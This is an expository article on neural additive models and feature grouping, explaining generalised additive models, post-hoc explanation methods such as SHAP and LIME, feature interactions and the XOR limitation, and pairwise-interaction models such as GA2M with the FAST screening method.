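# Neural additive models and feature grouping: how shared sub-networks trade single-feature explanations for accuracy

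## Additive models, interactions and explanation by construction

An additive model predicts by computing a number, called a term, from each input variable or small set of variables and adding the terms up. Statisticians have fitted such models since the 1980s, mostly to tabular data, with a row for each patient, borrower or house and a column for each measurement. In a neural additive model, a more recent version from machine learning, a small neural network computes each term. A plot of a term that depends on a single variable shows everything the model does with that variable. But a sum of single-variable terms cannot express every pattern in data, and the usual remedy, feeding several variables into one term, makes the model harder to interpret.

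A feature is one input variable of a model, such as age or blood pressure. The model uses the features of a case to compute a score, which is the sum before any conversion into a prediction. If the outcome is a quantity, such as a house price, the score is usually the prediction itself. If the outcome is yes or no, the score is the log-odds of yes, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of yes. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, and log-odds of −2 to about 0.12. Log-odds are convenient for addition because they can take any value, whereas probabilities must stay between 0 and 1.

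### The generalised additive model

Linear regression gives every feature a fixed weight, so one more year of age adds the same amount at 30 as at 80. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, replaced each weighted feature with a function of that feature. In present-day notation their model is

g(E[y]) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The features are x₁ to xₙ, y is the outcome, and E[y] is the average outcome among cases with those feature values. The right-hand side is the score. The link function g converts the average outcome to the scale of the score. In ordinary regression it leaves the average unchanged, and for yes/no outcomes it turns a probability into log-odds. Each fⱼ is a shape function. Hastie and Tibshirani gave these functions no set formula and estimated them from the data with a smoother, which in its simplest form replaces each outcome with an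 average over neighbouring cases.

They also required every shape function to average zero over the data. Otherwise, one could add a constant to f₁ and subtract it from f₂ without changing any prediction, so the height of each function would be arbitrary. With this rule, a positive value means that the feature raises the score relative to the average, and a negative value means that it lowers it.

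In a made-up model of the risk of dying in hospital, b = −2, the age function is 0.9 at age 70 and 0.1 at age 50, and the blood-pressure function is 0.4 at the patient's reading. A 70-year-old with that reading scores −2 + 0.9 + 0.4 = −0.7, a probability of about 0.33. A 50-year-old scores 0.8 lower than a 70-year-old with the same blood pressure, whatever that pressure is. If the task needs a yes-or-no answer, the model applies a threshold to the score. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) defines the classifier this way, with the answer 1 if the score is at least 0 and 0 otherwise.

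Shape functions can be smooth curves, collections of decision trees or neural networks. A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights to reduce prediction error. Networks can approximate very complicated functions, so a neural shape function can fit almost any curve, but it still depends only on its own feature.

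### Explanation by construction and explanation afterwards

A generalised additive model can be read by plotting each fⱼ against xⱼ. With the plots and the constant b, a person could work out any prediction by hand, reading off one height per feature and adding them to b. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Additive Models*, call such plots "an exact description" of how the model computes a prediction. Because the plots show the model's own functions, explaining it requires no separate procedure.

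The alternative is to train a black box, a model too complicated for a person to follow, and explain it afterwards. Two post-hoc methods dominate. LIME, which Ribeiro and Singh introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), explains one prediction at a time. It generates random variants of the case, collects the black box's predictions for them, and fits a simple model to those predictions, giving more weight to variants close to the original. The simple model is usually linear with few terms, and its coefficients are the explanation. They depend on the random variants, and *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that small changes in the sampling can produce different explanations for the same patient.

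SHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, is based on game theory. The method treats the features of a case as if they were revealed one by one. At each stage it takes the model's average output with the revealed features held at their actual values and the others varying as they do in the data. Revealing feature j shifts that average, and the SHAP value of j is the mean shift over all possible orders. For an additive score, the shift is fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the average of fⱼ in every order. This is the height of the centred shape function at xⱼ, which was already on the plot. In other models the shift depends on which features were revealed earlier, and the SHAP value averages many different shifts into one number.

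Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a post-hoc explanation has to be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box everywhere, it would be an interpretable model itself, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the person affected cannot tell which ones. An explanation can also closely match a model's outputs while using quite different features. Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may well not depend on race, except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

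That argument shows that some gap must exist, but not that it is large. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) made the worry more precise. Suppose a user knows only the model's function class and receives one prediction with its explanation. They call the explanation informative if it narrows the predictions the model could be making on other cases. They proved that SHAP values are uninformative in this sense if the model can be any decision tree, but informative if the tree's depth is bounded. So a SHAP value supports conclusions about the model's behaviour on other cases only if the user already knows that the model is simple. Günther and colleagues see less of a problem when people use explanations to explore data or debug code.

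Researchers also disagree about how much accuracy a readable model gives up. Lundberg and Lee begin by observing that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets. Rudin calls the idea of a necessary trade-off a myth, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. She recalls a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, in which the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, though one project cannot settle the question for all data.

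An additive model is interpretable only if its features are, as Agarwal and colleagues note in a footnote. Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022), in *The Need for Interpretable Features*, report from their experience with real applications that even plain regression can be impossible to understand when its features mean nothing to the people using it. A doctor would learn very little from even a flawless curve for "component 7 of the compressed laboratory data". A curve also describes the model, which may not match how the world works. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, argue for restraint in calling such models interpretable, partly because different sets of curves can predict equally well.

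### What an interaction is

Two features interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. That is in substance the definition in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008), and for two yes/no features it comes down to four numbers. Let F(x₁, x₂) be the score. Switching x₁ from 0 to 1 changes the score by F(1,1) − F(0,1) if x₂ is 1, and by F(1,0) − F(0,0) if x₂ is 0. The difference between these two effects is the mixed difference:

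F(1,1) − F(1,0) − F(0,1) + F(0,0)

The mixed difference F(1,1) − F(1,0) − F(0,1) + F(0,0) is always zero for an additive score F = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂). The constant b cancels because it is added twice and subtracted twice. The f₁ terms cancel because f₁(1) appears in F(1,1) and −F(1,0), while f₁(0) appears in −F(0,1) and F(0,0). The f₂ terms cancel in the same way. Conversely, if the mixed difference is zero, the four values lie on a plane, so they can be written as a constant plus single-feature terms.

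When features take many values, two features don't interact only if the mixed difference is zero on every rectangle of four points, so checking one rectangle is not enough. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, give ReLU(x₁ + x₂) as a simple function with an interaction. When each feature is 0 or 1, the function's values at the four corners are 2, 1, 1 and 0, and the mixed difference is zero. When each feature is −1 or 1, the values are 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the mixed difference is 2. For smooth functions, the corresponding test is whether the mixed second derivative is zero everywhere.

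Whether two features interact depends on the scale. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) gives the example of xy, which has an interaction, while log(xy) has none because it equals log x + log y. The same thing happens in every additive model for yes/no outcomes. Suppose the log-odds start at −4 and each of two features adds 2. The log-odds are additive, but the probabilities are about 0.02 with neither feature, 0.12 with either one alone and 0.50 with both. Adding a feature therefore raises the probability by about 0.10 when the other is absent and 0.38 when it is present, a mixed difference of 0.28. So even when a model has no interactions in its log-odds, a patient's probability can respond more strongly to one feature when another is present.

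### Why no sum computes exclusive-or

Exclusive-or (XOR) is the function of two yes/no features that equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Its mixed difference is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, so no additive score can equal it. A classifier's score, however, only needs to fall on the correct side of a threshold. AND, which is 1 when both features are 1, has a mixed difference of 1, but an additive classifier can still compute it by answering 1 when x₁ + x₂ is at least 1.5. No additive score can classify XOR correctly, whatever the threshold.

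Suppose that f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂), followed by a threshold t, did compute XOR. (Any constant b can move into t.) Write p = f₁(0), q = f₁(1), r = f₂(0) and s = f₂(1). The four possible inputs then impose four inequalities:

- input (0,0), answer 0: p + r < t
- input (1,0), answer 1: q + r ≥ t
- input (0,1), answer 1: p + s ≥ t
- input (1,1), answer 0: q + s < t

Adding the first and last inequalities gives p + q + r + s < 2t. Adding the middle two gives p + q + r + s ≥ 2t. These cannot both hold, so no such functions exist.

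The proof holds for any functions f₁ and f₂, so larger networks, longer training and more data make no difference. Applying the logistic function to the score before the threshold does not help either, because it preserves the order of scores. An additive classifier can classify at most three of the four inputs correctly, for instance by outputting 1 whenever at least one feature is 1.

One function that takes in both features at once has no difficulty:

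f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂

XOR takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 0 at (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). In *SUPERMAN*, Bechler-Speicher, Zerio and colleagues (2025) use XOR to justify grouping features in their graph models. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) shows that XOR is what remains of any interaction between two yes/no features after the single-feature effects are removed. For example, AND equals (x₁ + x₂ − XOR)/2, and OR equals (x₁ + x₂ + XOR)/2.

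XOR also shows how SHAP handles an interaction. If the four inputs are equally common, the SHAP values are +¼ for each feature at (1,0) and −¼ for each at (1,1). The first feature has the value 1 in both cases but gets opposite signs, and neither explanation alone shows that the second feature is the reason. *InstaSHAP* (2025) proves more generally that SHAP can represent every function in a class faithfully only if the class contains no interactions.

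### Groups of features

If two features interact, then, some term of the sum has to take in both. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, write the general form as

F(x) = b + Σ f_T(x_T), with one term for each group T in a chosen family of groups

A group T is a set of features, x_T denotes their values, and f_T is a function, here a sub-network, of those features alone. The order of the model is the size of its largest group. Groups overlap if they share a feature and are disjoint otherwise. For example, a hospital model might have five features: (1) age, (2) blood pressure, (3) heart rate, (4) creatinine and (5) urea. The last two are blood measures of kidney function.

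| Family of groups | Order | Kind | Pairs that can interact |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, {5} | 1 | disjoint | none |
| {1}, {2,3}, {4,5} | 2 | disjoint | 2–3, 4–5 |
| {1,2}, {2,3}, {4,5} | 2 | overlapping | 1–2, 2–3, 4–5 |
| {1,2,3}, {4,5} | 3 | disjoint | 1–2, 1–3, 2–3, 4–5 |
| {1,2,3,4,5} | 5 | one group | all ten |

In the overlapping family of order two, blood pressure can interact with age and with heart rate, but age and heart rate cannot interact with each other. To keep both interactions in disjoint groups, a modeller has to merge the two pairs into {1,2,3}. The merged term also allows age and heart rate to interact, and it allows a three-way interaction, in which the way two features interact depends on the third. Tsang and colleagues merge overlapping pairs in this way when they detect interactions in trained models. Feature effects are easier to keep track of in a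 disjoint family because each feature affects the score through exactly one term, whereas the overlapping groups spread the effect of blood pressure over two.

The first row of the table is the generalised additive model of Hastie and Tibshirani, and the last is an unrestricted network. *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (2022) notes that when one of the groups contains every feature, the model has exactly the capacity of the network that computes that group's term. Such a model is still additive, but additivity no longer restricts what it can represent. According to *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022), people often consider models of order one, two or three interpretable as long as they contain few interactions.

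The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of features. Five features allow 31 groups, and twenty allow more than a million, of which 190 are pairs. Zhang and colleagues note that most models stop at pairs. One reason is this rapid growth, and the other is that people can still read a plot of two features.

### Measures of accuracy

Comparisons between these models use three measures. Root mean squared error (RMSE), for numerical outcomes, is the square root of the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, and lower is better. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC or AUROC), for yes/no outcomes, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) averages a model's precision over all levels of recall.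 Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive, and recall is the share of positive cases that the model flags.

Chance level for the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is the share of positive cases in the data. In an intensive-care dataset that Bechler-Speicher and colleagues use, about 93% of cases are positive, so a random ranking would score about 0.93. Metric names also need checking, because Agarwal and colleagues head their classification results "AUC" but describe the measure as AUPRC.

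## One sub-network per feature

In the simplest grouping, each feature has its own term. A neural additive model (NAM) computes each term with a separate small network, or sub-network, and all the sub-networks are trained together. Statisticians tried this design with much smaller networks two decades before it got its current name.

### Generalised additive neural networks

In *Neural Networks and Statistical Models*, Sarle (1994) explained neural networks to statisticians as a form of nonlinear regression. Sarle also drew the generalised additive model as a network in which every input has its own hidden units, the units between input and output. Potts (1999) turned the drawing into a fitting procedure for what he called generalised additive neural networks. Each shape function started in the form

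f(x) = w₀x + w₁ tanh(w₂x + w₃)

The first term is a straight line. The function tanh is S-shaped and rises from −1 to 1, so the second term can bend the line. After fitting these four weights for every feature, the analyst looked at plots of partial residuals. A feature's partial residual is the outcome minus the constant and the contributions of all the other features, which is the part left for this feature to explain. If the residuals followed a straight line, the analyst deleted the hidden unit. If the fitted curve missed a bend in them, the analyst added another unit, refitted the model and checked the plots again.

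The manual work kept the networks small, typically between one and five hidden units per feature, according to Agarwal and colleagues. It was also subjective, since two analysts could read the same plot differently. Later researchers automated these decisions with a search program that added or removed units and ranked the resulting models by the Schwarz criterion, a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises every extra parameter. In one dataset of sulphate deposits at 179 places in the United States, the plots left it unclear whether the longitude curve needed a second hidden unit. The extra unit added three parameters and barely reduced the error, so the model without it ranked higher.

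### Training all the sub-networks at once

Unlike Potts, Agarwal and colleagues made each sub-network far larger than its curve should need and relied on training to keep the curve reasonable. One of their two designs has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 ReLU units, giving 6,401 adjustable weights per feature, compared with four in Potts's starting form. The other has a single layer of 1,024 units of a special kind.

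Training uses backpropagation, the standard method for working out how a small change in each weight would change the error. For a yes/no task, the error on one case is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer. Let p be the predicted probability of yes, let y be 1 if the true answer is yes and 0 if it is no, and let θ be any weight in the sub-network of feature k. Then

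change in error per unit change in θ = (p − y) × (change in fₖ(xₖ) per unit change in θ)

The factor p − y is the same for every sub-network, because every output enters the sum in the same way. If the true answer is yes and the model gives it a probability of 0.27, the factor is −0.73, and training pushes all the contributions for that case upwards. This shared factor is the only connection between the sub-networks. The age network never receives a patient's blood pressure, but the size of its correction depends on p, which depends partly on the blood-pressure network. Each sub-network therefore learns to account for what the others leave unexplained. If two features carry nearly the same information, the shared factor does little to determine how they should divide the effect, and their separate curves can be misleading.

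### Sharp jumps and the ExU unit

Many real shape functions are smooth apart from a few sudden steps. In intensive-care data, risk can drop at a threshold where doctors begin a treatment. Agarwal and colleagues found that ordinary networks miss such steps even when they have plenty of units. They tested this with one feature that took 100 evenly spaced values between −1 and 1. For each value, they drew a random probability between 0.1 and 0.9 and generated 100 yes/no labels from it, so the correct curve jumped from each value to the next. A network with 1,024 ReLU units still produced a fairly smooth curve after 10,000 passes through the data, and so did one with three hidden layers.

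An ordinary ReLU unit computes the larger of 0 and wx + c. To make a curve rise by 1 between x = 0.50 and x = 0.51, one unit must switch on at 0.50 and add a slope of 100, and another must switch on at 0.51 and add a slope of −100 to level the curve off. Training starts from much smaller weights and changes them in small steps. Until the two slopes cancel, the curve keeps rising or falling to the right of the jump, which spoils the fit there. Changing w also moves the point where a unit switches on, −c/w.

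The "exp-centered" or ExU unit computes

h(x) = f(e^w (x − b))

Here b alone sets where the unit switches on, and e^w is the slope. A slope of 100 requires a w of only about 4.6, so small changes in w can make a curve much steeper. For f, Agarwal and colleagues used a ReLU capped at 1. The unit then outputs 0 up to b, rises to 1 over a distance of e^(−w), and stays at 1, so a jump in one place does not tilt the rest of the curve. They initialized w at around 3 to 4, which gives slopes of roughly 20 to 55. The network's curve is therefore jagged before training begins, which they found crucial for fitting jumps.

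ExU units make steep functions easier to learn in training, but they do not enlarge the set of functions that a network can represent. In the test, the difficulty with ordinary units disappeared when every training step used the whole dataset instead of a small batch. On real data the benefit of ExU units varied. In predicting deaths in intensive care, NAMs with ExU units produced jumpier curves than NAMs with ordinary units but scored about the same. In detecting card fraud, ExU units raised the score from about 0.974 to 0.980. For the two datasets with numerical outcomes, tuning favoured ordinary ReLU units.

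A layer of 1,024 steep units can also reproduce noise. Agarwal and colleagues restrained it with four kinds of regularisation, meaning changes to training that discourage needless complexity:

- Dropout switches off hidden units at random during training, so no jump can depend on a single unit.
- Weight decay penalises large weights.
- An output penalty grows with the average squared contribution, which keeps a curve near zero unless the data support a larger effect.
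- Feature dropout switches off whole sub-networks at random, which encourages correlated features to share an effect.

An automatic search set the strength of each regularization method. It chose a dropout rate of 0.8 for the fraud data, which shows how strongly the ExU units needed to be regularized there. It turned feature dropout off for all four datasets in the main results, so those results don't show whether spreading effects over correlated features helps.

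Agarwal and colleagues also trained ensembles, or sets of models fitted to different random splits of the data. Averaging the scores of several additive models gives another additive model, whose curves are the averages of theirs, so an ensemble is as easy to read as a single model. They plot each member's curve as a faint line over shading that shows how much data lies in each region. The lines usually spread apart where there are few cases, and the curve deserves little trust there.

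### From centred curves to a probability

After training, Agarwal and colleagues subtract from each curve its average over the training data. Adding these averages to the constant keeps the predictions unchanged. If the raw curves for age, blood pressure and heart rate average 0.6, −0.2 and 0, and the raw constant is −2.4, the new constant is −2.4 + 0.6 − 0.2 + 0 = −2.0. In an intensive-care dataset, where the average patient is very ill, a contribution of zero means average, not healthy.

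Suppose that this invented model gives a patient +0.8 for age, +0.5 for heart rate and −0.3 for blood pressure. The probability is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), and the prediction builds up as follows:

| Terms included | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| constant | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| constant, age | −1.2 | 0.23 |
| constant, age, heart rate | −0.7 | 0.33 |
| constant, age, heart rate, blood pressure | −1.0 | 0.27 |

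In this order, blood pressure lowers the probability by 0.06. If it came straight after the constant, it would lower the probability by only 0.03, from 0.12 to 0.09. A statement such as "blood pressure reduced this patient's risk by six percentage points" therefore depends on the order of addition. Blood pressure's contribution to the score, which is in log-odds, is −0.3 in any order and for every patient with that reading. This multiplies the odds by e^(−0.3), or about 0.74.

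Centring also means that deleting a curve doesn't change the average score, because the curve averages zero. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that deletion introduces no bias into the predictions. This holds exactly for the score, but the average probability can still shift slightly, because the same change in log-odds can produce different changes in probability.

### Accuracy in the original experiments

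Agarwal and colleagues' main comparison, published in 2021, covers deaths in intensive care (the MIMIC-II dataset), card fraud, California house prices and FICO credit scores. The main competing model was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that builds each shape function from a very large number of small decision trees, with each new tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost also adds up trees, but its trees can combine features freely.

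| Model | MIMIC-II, AUC | Card fraud, AUC | California Housing, RMSE | FICO, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic or linear regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Single decision tree | 0.768 | 0.956 | 0.720 | 4.900 |
| NAM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| EBM | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| XGBoost | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Unrestricted neural network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

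On every dataset, the difference in accuracy between the NAM and the EBM was smaller than the variation between test splits, so neural networks did not make additive models more accurate than trees already had. Agarwal and colleagues instead emphasize flexibility, since a NAM can be part of any larger system that trains by backpropagation.

The loss of accuracy from additivity varied widely between datasets. On MIMIC-II the unrestricted network scored only 0.002 higher than the NAM, far less than the variation between splits, although XGBoost scored 0.014 higher. On California Housing the NAM's error was 14% higher than the unrestricted network's. Location probably explains much of that gap. The NAM's longitude curve jumps at about 122.5° and 118.5° west, roughly the longitudes of San Francisco and Los Angeles. But an additive model must apply each jump at every latitude, so it also raises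 the predicted price of districts far to the north or south of the city.

Later experiments suggest that the housing gap is larger than this table shows. *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability* (Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan, 2022) repeated the comparison with its own data split and tuning. The errors for the NAM (0.572), the EBM (0.559) and an unrestricted network (0.501) were close to the earlier ones, but XGBoost's error was 0.443. The NAM's error was 29% higher than XGBoost's.

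The two "AUC" columns may well show AUROC rather than AUPRC. An AUPRC of 0.98 would be remarkable on the fraud data, where only 0.172% of transactions are fraudulent, and Radenovic and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.977 for a NAM on the same data.

### Backfitting and shared basis functions

Joint training is not the only way to fit one network per feature. Ortega-Fernandez and Sestelo (2026), in *neuralGAM*, present a package for the statistical language R that trains the networks separately. It relies on backfitting, the classical method for additive models, which uses the same partial residuals that Potts's analysts inspected by eye. For a numerical outcome, the Ortega-Fernandez and Sestelo procedure runs as follows:

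1. Set the constant to the average outcome and every curve to zero.
2. For one feature, subtract the constant and all the other curves from the outcomes. If the outcome is 10, the constant 4 and the other contributions add up to 3.5, the residual is 2.5.
3. Train that feature's network for one pass through the data to predict the residuals from the feature alone.
4. Centre the new curve at zero and move on to the next feature.
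5. Repeat the cycle until the curves almost stop changing.

For yes/no outcomes, backfitting needs an outer loop, called local scoring, because the model's scores are log-odds and can't meaningfully be subtracted from a 0 or a 1. The loop replaces each outcome with a working value, which is the current score plus the prediction error converted to the log-odds scale. Backfitting runs on these working values, and the loop then recomputes them from the new scores.

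Each network trains on its own, so the user can choose a different size and type for every feature, or make some terms straight lines. The package also draws confidence bands by leaving dropout on after training, running each network many times and measuring how much the outputs vary. This requires only one trained model, not an ensemble of them.

Ortega-Fernandez and Sestelo tested the neuralGAM package on about 28,600 flights that left Newark airport in the last three months of 2013. They predicted late arrival from departure delay, time in the air, temperature and humidity. Their table of results gives neuralGAM an AUROC of 0.819 and an unrestricted network 0.838 (the text has slightly lower figures for both). An additive model made of splines, which are smooth curves pieced together from polynomials, also reached 0.838 with the same four features. An additive model can therefore match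 the unrestricted network on this task, so neuralGAM's lower score must come from how it fitted the curves rather than from missing interactions.

Radenovic and colleagues changed the networks themselves. In their neural basis model, a single network takes in one number and puts out the values of B basis functions, h₁ to h_B. Every feature goes through this same network separately, and each shape function is a weighted sum of the outputs:

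fᵢ(xᵢ) = aᵢ₁h₁(xᵢ) + aᵢ₂h₂(xᵢ) + … + aᵢ_B h_B(xᵢ)

If one basis function were a steady rise and another a hump, the age curve might be mostly the rise and the blood-pressure curve mostly the hump. Training fits the basis functions and the weights together. The features share a network but cannot interact, because the network takes one feature at a time. The reader can still plot each fᵢ and ignore the basis functions.

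Sharing reduces the number of parameters when there are many features. In the usual configuration, with B = 100, the shared network has 62,820 parameters and each feature adds 101, compared with about 6,400 per feature in a NAM. The two designs are about the same size at ten features, but the NAM is almost nine times larger at 100 features and about 39 times larger at 1,000.

The gain in accuracy was small. On California Housing the error fell from 0.572 to 0.564, and on MIMIC-II the AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.855. But the curves became much more repeatable. Radenovic and colleagues trained each kind of model 100 times on the housing data from different random starting weights and measured how much the curves varied between runs. The average standard deviation was 0.99 for NAMs and 0.20 for neural basis models, and the NAM curves varied most where data were scarce. For someone interpreting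 the curves, this matters more than the small gain in accuracy, because a pattern in a curve that disappears when the model is retrained is poor evidence about the data.

With many features, a reader may also want fewer curves. *Sparse Neural Additive Model* (2022) adds a penalty to the training error:

λ (‖Θ₁‖ + ‖Θ₂‖ + … + ‖Θₙ‖)

Θⱼ is the list of all weights in feature j's sub-network, ‖Θⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary weight decay uses the sum of squares without the root, so its pull towards zero weakens as the weights shrink. The pull of ‖Θⱼ‖ does not weaken, so it can bring an entire sub-network to exactly zero and remove the feature from the model. Statisticians call this group sparsity. Each group is the set of weights in one sub-network, not a set of features, so every feature that remains in the model keeps its own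 curve.

On a dataset of superconducting materials, the penalty cut the number of features from 131 to 72 and raised the mean squared error only from 274 to 280. On the COMPAS data, it kept 5 of 13 features and scored an AUC of 0.745, against 0.714 for an ordinary NAM. But logistic regression with a comparable penalty scored 0.743, so fitting curves barely improved the score there. *Sparse Neural Additive Model* also proves that, under certain conditions, a simplified version of the method that trains only the last layer of each sub-network can select exactly the right features.

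### Reading and editing the curves

Subject experts can check the whole model because its curves cover every possible case. Agarwal and colleagues reviewed the MIMIC-II curves with doctors. Most of the curves matched medical knowledge: risk was lowest at a normal heart rate and rose steeply after the age of 80. The doctors thought one seemingly wrong result, a lower risk for patients with AIDS than for others, was probably correct. AIDS is among the more treatable reasons for being in intensive care, so these patients tend not to have something worse.

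Another curve exposed a flaw in the data. Risk dropped suddenly when the PF ratio, a measure of how well oxygen passes from the lungs into the blood, was exactly 332. Most patients had never had this measurement, and whoever prepared the data had filled the gaps with the average, 332. Doctors often skip the test when a patient seems normal in this respect, so the patients at 332 were healthier than their recorded value suggested. A single accuracy figure would not have revealed the problem, since the dip improves predictions on data prepared the same way, but the dip could do harm in a hospital that measures everyone.

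Agarwal and colleagues compare two applicants in the credit data to show how the model produces individual predictions. What raised the high-scoring applicant's score most was having credit accounts with an average age of 235 months and using none of the available revolving credit. Having 57 credit agreements and still owing 68% of the original instalment loans lowered the other applicant's score most. Because these contributions are exact, an applicant who disputes the result can see which entries to challenge.

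The curves do not show what an intervention would achieve. For example, predicted risk falls when bilirubin, a waste product of red blood cells, rises above 50, but this does not mean that raising a patient's bilirubin would help. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the risk falls because patients at this level start to receive dialysis and other intensive treatment.

Finally, the model's owner can edit one term at a time. If doctors judge part of a curve to be wrong, they can redraw it, and setting a curve to zero removes that feature's term. In the invented example, deleting the blood-pressure curve would raise the patient's score from −1.0 to −0.7 and the probability from 0.27 to 0.33. Because the other curves stay as they were, the edited model generally differs from one trained without blood pressure.

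Agarwal and colleagues recommend this kind of deletion for removing racial bias. They trained a NAM on reoffending records from Broward County, Florida, and its race curve assigned a higher risk to Black defendants than to white or Asian ones. They advise keeping race in the model during training and deleting its curve afterwards, although this makes the model somewhat less accurate. If developers leave race out from the start, correlated features such as criminal history can absorb its effect, and the bias becomes harder to find. However, deleting the curve removes only the race term, so any part of the effect that the other curves absorbed during training remains.

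A single set of curves can hide differences between groups. Agarwal and colleagues also trained a NAM on the same records with separate outputs for men and women. Each feature had several sub-networks, and each output used its own weighted sum of them, so the curves could differ by sex. The overall AUROC hardly changed, at 0.739 compared with 0.737 for the ordinary NAM. But the severity of the charge mattered almost twice as much for women as for men, and the race curve had a different shape. Men made up 81% of the data, so the ordinary NAM's race curve resembled the men's. Giving each sex its own curves amounts to letting sex interact with every other feature.

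## Sub-networks for pairs of features

A pair is the smallest group that allows an interaction, and its shape function still fits on an ordinary plot. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, added a limited number of pairs to the generalised additive model. They called the result GA2M, for generalised additive model plus interactions:

g(E[y]) = b + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

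The first sum runs over single features and the second over the chosen pairs. Each fⱼₖ takes two numbers and returns one, so a heatmap can show the whole function, with one feature on each axis and colour for the contribution to the score. To work out a prediction by hand, a person also has to read one colour from each heatmap.

The invented intensive-care patient from the previous section had a score of −1.0 and a probability of 0.27. Suppose the model also has a heatmap for age and heart rate, which adds 0.4 to this patient's score because a fast heart rate is more dangerous in old age. The score becomes −0.6 and the probability 0.35. A younger patient with the same heart rate might get −0.1 from the heatmap. In the California housing data, a heatmap of longitude and latitude can raise predicted prices around San Francisco without raising them far to the north and south.

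In a neural version, a pair's sub-network has two inputs instead of one, which adds only 64 weights to the 6,401 in the three-layer design. But D features form D(D − 1)/2 pairs, so 20 features have 190 pairs, 100 have 4,950 and 500 have 124,750. Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, calculated that a neural additive model with every pair of 500 features would need 849.8 million parameters. On a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, they could not run such models with more than about 100 features. Even with 20 features, the 190 heatmaps are too many for a reader to check carefully, so a person or a procedure has to choose which pairs to include.

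### Screening pairs on the residuals

Lou and colleagues could in principle have fitted a full function for every pair and kept those that reduced the error most. That is too slow for more than a few features, so their screening method, FAST, fits something much cruder:

1. Fit the best model with single-feature terms only, and compute its residuals.
2. Take one pair and divide its plane into four quadrants, with one cut on each feature.
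3. Predict the average residual in each quadrant and compute the squared error that remains.
4. Try every combination of cuts and keep the lowest error as the pair's score.
5. Rank all the pairs and pass the best K to the model, with K depending on the computing power available.

If quadrant r contains nᵣ cases with an average residual of mᵣ, the four averages reduce the sum of squared residuals by

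n₁m₁² + n₂m₂² + n₃m₃² + n₄m₄²

With 100 cases in each quadrant, a pair that behaves like XOR, with average residuals of −0.5 in two opposite quadrants and +0.5 in the other two, reduces the squared error by 100. A pair whose averages are all ±0.05 reduces it by 1 and ranks far lower. The method must use residuals because two features with strong separate effects would also produce four different averages in the raw outcomes.

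FAST is quick because it sorts each feature's values into a few bins and keeps running totals. Once it has the total for one quadrant, it gets the others by subtraction. For example, if 120 of 200 cases lie to the left of one cut, 90 lie below the other, and 70 lie in the lower left, then the upper left contains 50, the lower right 20 and the upper right 60. Sums of residuals work the same way. FAST therefore reads the data once per pair, however many cuts it tries.

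Lou and colleagues tested FAST on an artificial function of ten features, in which 11 of the 45 pairs truly interact. With 10,000 cases, FAST ranked ten of the 11 at the top in about ten seconds. A method called Grove, which trains models with and without each interaction, found all 11 but took almost a week. With 100 features, however, FAST needed at least a million cases to raise its average precision above 0.7, where 1 means that every true interaction ranks above every false one.

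FAST can also select false pairs when features are correlated. In another test, Lou and colleagues took a feature with no effect on the outcome, x₆, and made it correlate strongly with x₁, which truly interacts with x₂. Because FAST evaluates each pair separately, it can mistake x₂ and x₆ for an interacting pair. The later fitting stage reduced this error by training all the selected pairs together. The true pair explained the residuals better, and the false pair's contribution soon shrank.

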